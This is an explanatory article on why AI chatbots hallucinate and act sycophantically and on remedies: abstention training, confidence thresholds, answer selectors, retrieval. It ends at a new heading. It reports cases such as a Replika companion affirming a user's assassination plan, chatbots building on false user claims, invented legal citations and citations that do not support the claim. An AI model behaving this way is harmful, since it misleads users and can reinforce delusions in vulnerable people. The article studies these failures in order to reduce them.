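# Designing AI systems to make fewer errors and to check and challenge what users say

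## How errors enter a conversation with an AI system

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which compute likely continuations of a text. People use them to look things up, to draft and check their work, and to talk about their own lives. Errors can enter a conversation when the system states something false, or when the user does and the system builds on it. Developers and researchers have proposed remedies for both, ranging from models that can answer "I don't know" to tools that point out possible problems in the user's work.

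A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Sycophancy* is telling users what they seem to want to hear, at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. Both stem from how developers build language models.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred of these rounds. The model's input is a single sequence that contains the developer's instructions, everything the user has typed and the system's own earlier replies.

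The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in that expression refers to the world outside the text. A false sentence that many people have written counts in exactly the same way as a true one.

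A model learns some truths indirectly by learning to predict text. Most of what people write about the capital of France is right, so a model that predicts such text well will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This stops helping where the training text has little on a subject. If a user asks for a court case on some obscure point, the probabilities of the possible next words still have to add up to one, so the model produces something that looks like a case name. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research and the judge found citations and quotations in the brief that did not exist.

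A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score $r$, typically so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

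If A scores one point higher, it is therefore preferred about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF measures whether raters approve of an answer. Raters who know the subject or look it up will mark down a false answer, which pushes the model towards truth. Otherwise, they can judge only by how confident and polished the answer is, and perhaps by whether it matches what they already think. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. Developers now also train models on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics and code, so that the training signal depends on being right, but much of what people discuss with a chatbot can't be checked this way.

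### Errors from the system and errors from the user

Osler, who teaches at the University of Exeter, sorts errors by who introduces them into the conversation. Her paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*.

Osler's example of an error from the system adapts a thought experiment that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook, which he consults the way other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that has a record of past conversations. When Otto asks for his favourite places in New York, the reply includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art",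 which does not exist, among the real ones. Otto trusts the list, as he always has, and searches Manhattan for a museum he now "remembers". If the chatbot also generates a photograph with Otto in it, he may come to remember visiting the museum as well.

The user can also supply the error. Osler describes asking Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a vault in Switzerland. Claude treats this "difficult family situation" as true and suggests talking to the mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. Each suggestion is sensible in itself, but if there is no vault, a user who believed in one would leave with a plan of action and the impression that somebody had found the story credible.

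The user's claim is part of the text that the model continues, and in ordinary writing a statement of a problem is mostly followed by attempts to solve it. It is therefore unsurprising that a model would build on a mistaken claim instead of questioning it. Memory features extend this effect across conversations. Live Science notes that a system that recalls earlier exchanges can reinforce and expand the misconceptions in them.

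### A false belief with two contributors

Osler argues from these examples that a false belief can form across a person and a chatbot together. She relies on *distributed cognition*, the theory that thinking takes place partly in the tools and people around us. In her version, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking as it becomes more accessible and personalised, as the person trusts it more, and as more information passes back and forth. A chatbot that someone uses daily and tells everything is therefore much more a part of their thinking than a metro map they use on a three-day visit to a city.

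Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also answer. Osler thinks this matters because people check their sense of reality with each other. When she hears ringing, she asks her partner if they hear it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A married couple recalling a holiday will correct each other's details, although they can also talk each other into a shared mistake. A chatbot feels like a second opinion, but it starts from the user's own version of events. Osler points out in Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) that other people who share a delusion are harder to find ("I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket") and at least have a perspective of their own.

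Osler uses "hallucination" to mean the whole distorted process, including the person, which is much broader than how engineers use the word. She concedes that readers who dislike this usage can take the paper as an argument about delusions only, and that they can accept its practical point even if they reject distributed cognition altogether. This seems right, because Otto ends up looking for the museum in the same way whether or not his chatbot is literally part of his memory.

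### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

Osler's central case is the criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month writing to "Sarai", a companion he had created in the app Replika. The court heard that Chail and the chatbot had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, as Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for the BBC.

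According to Osler, Sarai's replies affirmed Chail's belief that he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. One reply described Sarai as "impressed", and another called his plan "very wise". A human confidant might have asked questions or looked alarmed, but Sarai agreed without challenging him. Osler concludes that Chail's delusion developed through his exchanges with the app.

The sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) complicate this story. The judge found that earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic, Chail had conceived the idea of killing the Queen. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December. Some of what followed closely fits Osler's description. The chatbot reassured Chail when he asked on 13 December whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and again when he asked on 22 December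 about striking earlier than planned. But when he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he had remembered this reply in the castle grounds and given himself up because of it, and the judge accepted that account.

Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence considered Chail psychotic at the time of the offences. The third, Professor Blackwood, did not, and thought Chail could still recognise that he was dealing with an AI. Even so, Blackwood wrote that the chatbot's supportive programming may have bolstered Chail's intentions. Dr Brown, who did diagnose psychosis, thought Chail particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and that his belief in an angel he could reach through the chatbot was a delusion. He sentenced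 Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, and a further five years on licence.

So the case is fair evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but poor evidence that it can start one. Osler notes that people with delusions seldom act on them, and speculates that Sarai's agreement may have helped lead Chail to act on his. He bought the crossbow three weeks before he opened the app, which counts against this, although the messages may still have encouraged him to continue.

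Psychiatrists are similarly careful about the wider phenomenon. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe an "amplification spiral", much like Osler's process, in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces highly personal content and validates what the user says without testing it against reality. They offer it as a research framework whose hypotheses still need testing. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the popular term "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim.

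Osler ends her paper by proposing that developers could use "more sophisticated guard-railing, built-in fact-checking, and reduced sycophancy" to build systems that introduce fewer errors and that check and challenge what users say. Her first doubt, given in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, is that a chatbot depends on users' own accounts of their lives, which it mostly cannot check, and lacks the experience of the world it would need to know when to push back. Her second is that companies are unlikely to discourage personal conversations, because these build the trust and attachment that bring users back.

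### Why fact-checking alone would miss sycophancy

Fact-checking and reduced sycophancy are rightly separate items in that proposal, because hallucination depends on a statement and the evidence for it, while sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the person who asked. Otto had shown no wish for a Yankee Museum, so the invention was only a hallucination. If a user insists that some diet cures migraine and the system makes up a clinical trial to support the claim, the reply is both a hallucination and sycophantic.

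A reply can also be sycophantic when every sentence in it is true. Suppose someone submits a plan for a café and asks for an opinion. The AI system replies, correctly, that the street is busy, the short menu will keep waste down, and ten years in restaurant kitchens is valuable experience. It doesn't mention that the rent in the plan is higher than the expected takings. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this omission.

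A user can check whether the system tailored its answer to them by submitting the same plan again, this time as the work of a rival they want to see fail. If the system now mentions the rent first, it tailored the earlier answer.

Often there is no factual claim to check. Osler reports that Chail asked Sarai whether she still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, and that Sarai replied, "Absolutely I do." Researchers call unwarranted approval of a person's actions, views or self-image *social sycophancy*, and much of what Chail read in December 2021 was of this kind. Better factual accuracy would have done little to prevent it.

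### Where a designer can act

Before any conversation takes place, a developer can train a model by rewarding it more for admitting that it has no record of a museum than for inventing a name, and more for commenting on the rent than for giving three compliments. This training affects every later conversation and can have side effects. A model trained too strongly to doubt will also question true claims.

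After the user sends a question, the system can fetch documents for the model to answer from, which engineers call *retrieval*. For Otto, a directory of New York museums or his own saved notes would be enough. After the model drafts a reply, a *checker*, meaning another program or a second model, can compare the draft with sources and remove any mention of the Yankee Museum before Otto sees it. But a checker that tests only the draft's claims will probably pass the advice about Switzerland, because the doubtful claim is in the user's message.

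When a user makes a claim, the system can accept it, look it up, ask how the user knows, or answer conditionally ("if the account exists, a lawyer could..."). Questioning every claim would make the product too tedious to use, so much of the difficulty is in choosing which ones to question.

The interface is everything around the text, including whether the screen shows sources, whether old conversations carry over into new ones, whether a reminder to take a break appears after some hours, and how far the product presents itself as a friend. Developers can also surround the model with *guardrails*, which are rules, classifiers or routing steps that block, change or redirect a response. Users control some of the settings, and Osler told Nautilus that using them is a good idea. But she doubts that they address the main problem, because the pull of these tools is social and emotional. She said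 that she loves talking to Claude even though she writes critically about AI all the time.

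## Training a model to say when it does not know

When Otto asked for his favourite places in New York, his chatbot could have answered that it had no record of a museum. Engineers call this *abstention*, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

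### Why some errors follow from pretraining

The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training text. No pattern predicts a birthday, so the text has to state it. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing text generation with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in their imagined test are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that

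$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

In this formula, $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, compares the model's total probability for the statements above the cut-off with their total probability in the training distribution.

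To prove this, suppose a share $s$ of all falsehoods lies above the cut-off. Each of them has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least $s$. Suppose also that true statements with a total probability $m$ in the training distribution lie below the cut-off. The model's total probability below the cut-off is then also $m$, give or take $\delta$. Each true statement there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this total. The rest falls on falsehoods. So err is at least $s + m - |V|/|E| - \delta$. Since half the test statements are true and half are false, $s + m$ is twice the misjudgement rate.

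For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small because every correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. Pretraining also keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

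By the same analysis, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This minimum builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

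These bounds apply to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Abstention would be a poor remedy for some errors, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It makes this error because it processes the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

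### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know the answer. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers in this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that includes something invented. The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

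The review of benchmarks shows only that guessing raises scores, and developers might still train models not to guess. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. In an early phase of their work, they trained two versions of each of three open models. One version earned a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, while the other lost points for a wrong answer. They then tested both versions on two sets of questions with a penalty for errors. The penalty-trained version did better in all six comparisons, by between 0.13 and 0.45 points per question, so the scoring rule used in training matters a great deal. But the penalty did not make the models useful. In five of the six cases, the penalty-trained version still scored slightly below zero, and a program that always says "I don't know" would score exactly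 zero.

### Scoring answers against a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

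At $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should answer, because its expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.) The same model should now abstain, because its expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points. With an 80 percent chance of being right, it should answer, because its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. Setting $t = 0$ removes the penalty, so the score becomes ordinary accuracy.

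Exams have long used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would also print the scoring rule in the question and apply it to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. Printing the rule matters because the right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the threshold is stated, evaluators can check whether the same model guesses freely at $t = 0$ and becomes cautious at $t = 0.9$.

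A test of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) illustrates the problem with accuracy as a measure. Withholding any answer that was inconsistent with a second attempt reduced both errors and accuracy on SimpleQA for every model, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject this method. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still raise accuracy whenever the search finds nothing useful.

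The proposal does not specify who would choose the thresholds, and it treats all errors on a question as equally bad. It also assumes that a model has a usable estimate of $p$, and whether training can provide one is an empirical question.

### Putting the score into reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several responses to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely. The obvious way to train the model to abstain is to use the threshold score as the reward.

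In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that each came with a random threshold and a statement of the scoring rule. This didn't work. The share of refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

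Terven and colleagues describe a difficulty that may contribute to such failures. They rescale the same rule so that a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$ and an abstention earns 0. Suppose the model responds to a question eight times without abstaining. A right answer then scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold $t$. Training compares the responses only with each other, so the threshold cancels out unless at least one of the eight is an abstention, which is unlikely if the model rarely abstains.

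Wu and colleagues had more success with a second design, in which the model states a confidence $p$ alongside its answer. Ordinary software then withholds the answer if $p$ is below the user's threshold. To train this, they averaged the threshold score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling it to stay between −1 and 1. The result is the reward

$$R = 2pv - p^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at the same confidence, but only 0.04 at a confidence of 0.2. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. The model therefore earns most by stating its actual chance of being right, and it still earns more for solving more problems.

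The researchers tested the trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Their main measure was how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The trained model scored 90 percent, compared with 79 percent for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning and 71 percent for GPT-5, which was only asked to state its confidence. The training did not reduce accuracy, which was 39.5 percent, compared with 36.1 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the trained model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the ordinary version.

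GPT-5 solved 68 percent of these problems, so the small model's only advantage was in separating its successes from its failures on the kind of problem it had trained on. The researchers also claim that this skill transfers to new subjects, but the evidence is weaker. On SimpleQA, the mathematics-trained model was right only 5.8 percent of the time. Its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones 70 percent of the time, up from 56 percent before training. But with a threshold of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and saying "I don't know" on just 54 percent of questions. Withheld right answers can account for at most 5.8 of the remaining 46 percentage points, so it must have given confident wrong answers to at least 40 percent of the questions. Always saying "I don't know" would have been correct about 94 percent of the time.

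### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and short factual questions with no documents to consult.

For the first route, they ran four variants of reinforcement learning with the threshold score, three times each. For the second, they built an *answer selector*. They had the original model produce four candidate answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, labelled each of the 8,000 answers right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to predict the label from the question and answer. They then used another 500 questions to adjust the selector's scores so that a score of 0.8 meant roughly an 80 percent chance that the answer was right. The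 system shows an answer only if its adjusted score exceeds the threshold.

The comparison also included a filter that needs less compute, which asks the original model whether its answer is true and calibrates the reply in the same way. The test used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which had appeared in the reinforcement learning. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over both thresholds and calculated from the published rates.

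| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Calibrated filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Answer selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

For every 100 questions, the selector gave about eleven more right answers than the filter and about as many wrong ones. The selector answered 30.9 percent of the questions, compared with 20.2 percent for the filter, and 14.5 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0 percent of the filter's. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter showed only two answers to 2,000 questions.

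Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but results varied so much between runs that no variant was reliably better than another. The model also made little use of the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, and the drop was just as small for a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold. This is consistent with the failure of the first design in Wu and colleagues. In both experiments, it worked better to estimate a probability first and have software apply the threshold.

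The comparison doesn't settle which route is better in general. The selector trained on four times as many questions as each reinforcement learning run, and more training might have changed the outcome. The selector also did badly on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, when it kept the calibration learned on TriviaQA. At the 0.85 threshold, 34 percent of the answers it showed were wrong. Above 15 percent, a system does worse than one that never answers, and the selector's average score was below zero.

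### Why models answer when they should abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found that models can guess even though something inside them distinguishes questions they can answer from those they can't. They examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

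Just before the model produced its first word, they compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an "I don't know". The margin between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin in favour of answering was also higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81 percent of the time, but it still favoured answering for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

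To find where this preference comes from, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and to each of the layers that process the information at each position. They first set the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as widely as possible. Then they pushed all the gates toward open and, separately, toward closed. Most gates moved, but a few, typically about 5 percent, did not. The researchers classed components whose gates stayed open as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed as promoting abstention.

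The components that promote answers mostly act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention act later. By then the preference for answering is often too strong to overturn. When the researchers amplified the later components by up to three times, unsupported answers fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

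Increasing a model's general tendency to abstain thus exchanges one kind of error for another. A small classifier that reads the individual components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. This suggests that the model loses some of the information about whether a question is answerable when it combines its components into a single preference.

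Nguyen and colleagues study only questions that nobody could answer from what was provided. The question of Kalai's birthday has an answer, but the model happens not to have learned it. A model may have a weaker internal signal for this kind of gap in its knowledge.

### How hallucination rates mislead

Even a simple measure of guessing can be hard to interpret. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 expert-level questions that test what models can recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on it, at 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent.

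These figures add up to more than 100 percent because the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) defined the rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5.5 did not correctly answer 43 percent of the questions, and it guessed wrongly on 86 percent of those, so it answered $0.43 \times 0.86$, or about 37 percent, of all questions wrongly. It abstained on only 6 percent. About 39 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

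Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is the $t = 0.5$ rule on a scale from −100 to 100. By this rule GPT-5.5 should score $57 - 37 = 20$. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* also gives it 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. The match for GPT-5.5 suggests that these points are index scores. If they are, the Gemini and Claude models' shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from their points and their hallucination rates, which The Decoder put at 50 and 36 percent.

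| Model (April 2026) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 | −13 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but the lowest score at both of these thresholds. At $t = 0.75$, all three models would score lower than one that always abstained, although they might have answered fewer questions if told about the higher penalty.

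A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. In June 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The model therefore abstained on 99 percent of the questions it did not get right, but the rate does not show how many it got right. A model can also become much more reliable without its rate changing. If a model's accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent and it still gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the remaining questions, its hallucination rate would stay at 86 percent, while the share of all questions it answered wrongly would fall from 37 to about 9 percent.

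So a hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy, how often it abstains and how hard the questions are. These figures don't measure how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, where most questions are easier than those in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis has since labelled the benchmark version 1.1, so the April results may not be comparable with newer ones.

### The cost in useful answers withheld

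A model that abstains will sometimes withhold a right answer. In the TriviaQA experiment, the selector removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with the original model, but it also removed about 19 right ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least 0.64 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.39. Questions about drug doses easily meet this condition. For someone trying to remember the name of a film, a guess may well be more useful than no answer, and a product that often says "I don't know" may also lose users.

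The selector may have withheld more correct answers than this. Terven and colleagues graded answers automatically by matching them against a list of accepted wordings. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. They did not choose these responses at random, so the proportion can't be applied to the whole test, but some of the withheld answers that were counted as errors were probably good. Because the selector learned from the same automatic labels, it may also have learned to reject right answers with unusual wording.

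A system can give a complete answer and highlight the parts that are doubtful. To make this possible, Wu and colleagues trained another version of their model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution. They had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the confidences into one number. Multiplying them worked poorly for individual steps. For example, a wrong ten-step solution with 80 percent confidence in every step gets a suitably low 11 percent overall, even though each step still looks fairly reliable. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to mark the weakest step. With this method, correct steps on BeyondAIME ranked above incorrect ones 79 percent of the time, up from 62 percent before training, with GPT-5 labeling which steps were correct.

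A model can also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second is much more likely to be true and still gives the user some information, but a test that accepts only the exact date would mark it wrong.

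## Answering from retrieved documents

A system that uses retrieval, also called *retrieval-augmented generation*, searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question. These passages can supply information the model lacks. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to answering with the book open instead of closed.

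The system forms a query, searches, selects passages, writes an answer from them and attaches citations. It can get even a simple question wrong. In the last days of May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each gave an answer to "Who is the Pope?" that named Francis. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reported these answers.

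### Forming a query

The system first turns the user's message into search terms. "Pope" alone would be a poor query, because it matches twelve years of articles about Francis just as well as a few weeks of articles about Leo. "Current pope May 2025" would work better. ChatEurope (2026), a media project whose chatbot answers questions about the EU from its partners' news articles, noticed that the chatbot did best with questions that named a topic, a place and a period. With more general questions, it was more likely to use articles from the wrong period.

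A query can also carry over the user's mistake. If someone asked in May 2025 what Pope Francis, who had died in April, had said that week, the system would probably search for Francis and find many older articles that treat him as alive. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The researchers think the search matched the invented name with the plaintiff, William Luther, and with the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short court order.

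A search can also turn up evidence against the mistake. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false claims that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false claims about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

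### Finding and selecting passages

A keyword search looks for documents that share words with the query. Many systems also use *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes one list, $q$, for the query and another, $d$, for each passage, and often ranks the passages by

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

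A similarity score near 1 means that the passage and the query are about similar things, but the passage may still be false, out of date or unhelpful. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated but similar-sounding legal term.

Sometimes the collection doesn't contain the answer. For example, an archive that ends in March 2025 covers the papacy but not Pope Leo. The system should then report that it found no answer, but a model that has learned to guess may answer from memory. ChatEurope's team says its approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. The chatbot received almost 89,700 messages in 16 months, and many users wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles can't give.

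A search usually returns more text than the system passes to the model, so the system has to choose which text to include. A long profile of Pope Francis from 2024 could easily rank above a short report of Pope Leo's election. Copilot told a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" because it had used a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as evidence. Both sources came from established broadcasters, so restricting the search to trusted publishers would not have prevented either error.

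### Writing the answer and citing it

The model can also misread a good source. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis in an answer that named him as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. The AI tool in Westlaw, a legal research service, reported that a court had recognised players' rights to digital content in the game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited only described what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

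Some systems add citations only after the model has written the text. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool worked this way, because it sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suggest that the software suppressed links to cases marked as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources out of the answer hid the origin of the claims most likely to be false.

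An AI system can cite a source that does not support its claim. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT a question about the pope and told it to use Yle's sources where possible. For part of its answer about Francis, ChatGPT linked to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which does not contain the claim. Yle's journalists call such links "ceremonial citations".

### Faithful answers and true answers

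An answer is *faithful* if its sources support it, and true if it matches the facts. Four possible answers to the pope question show that neither property guarantees the other.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited page supports it** | "Leo XIV", with a link to a report of his election | "Francis", with a link to a profile from 2024 |
| **The cited page does not support it** | "Leo XIV", with a link to the article about Yle | "Francis", with a link to the article about Yle |

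Retrieval makes a faithful answer possible, but whether that answer is true depends on the documents. A true but unfaithful answer also causes problems, because a reader who follows the link to check it or learn more will find nothing useful.

Companies have used the word "hallucination" in ways that blur this distinction. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was defensible only because the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet the same standard.

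### The test of legal research tools

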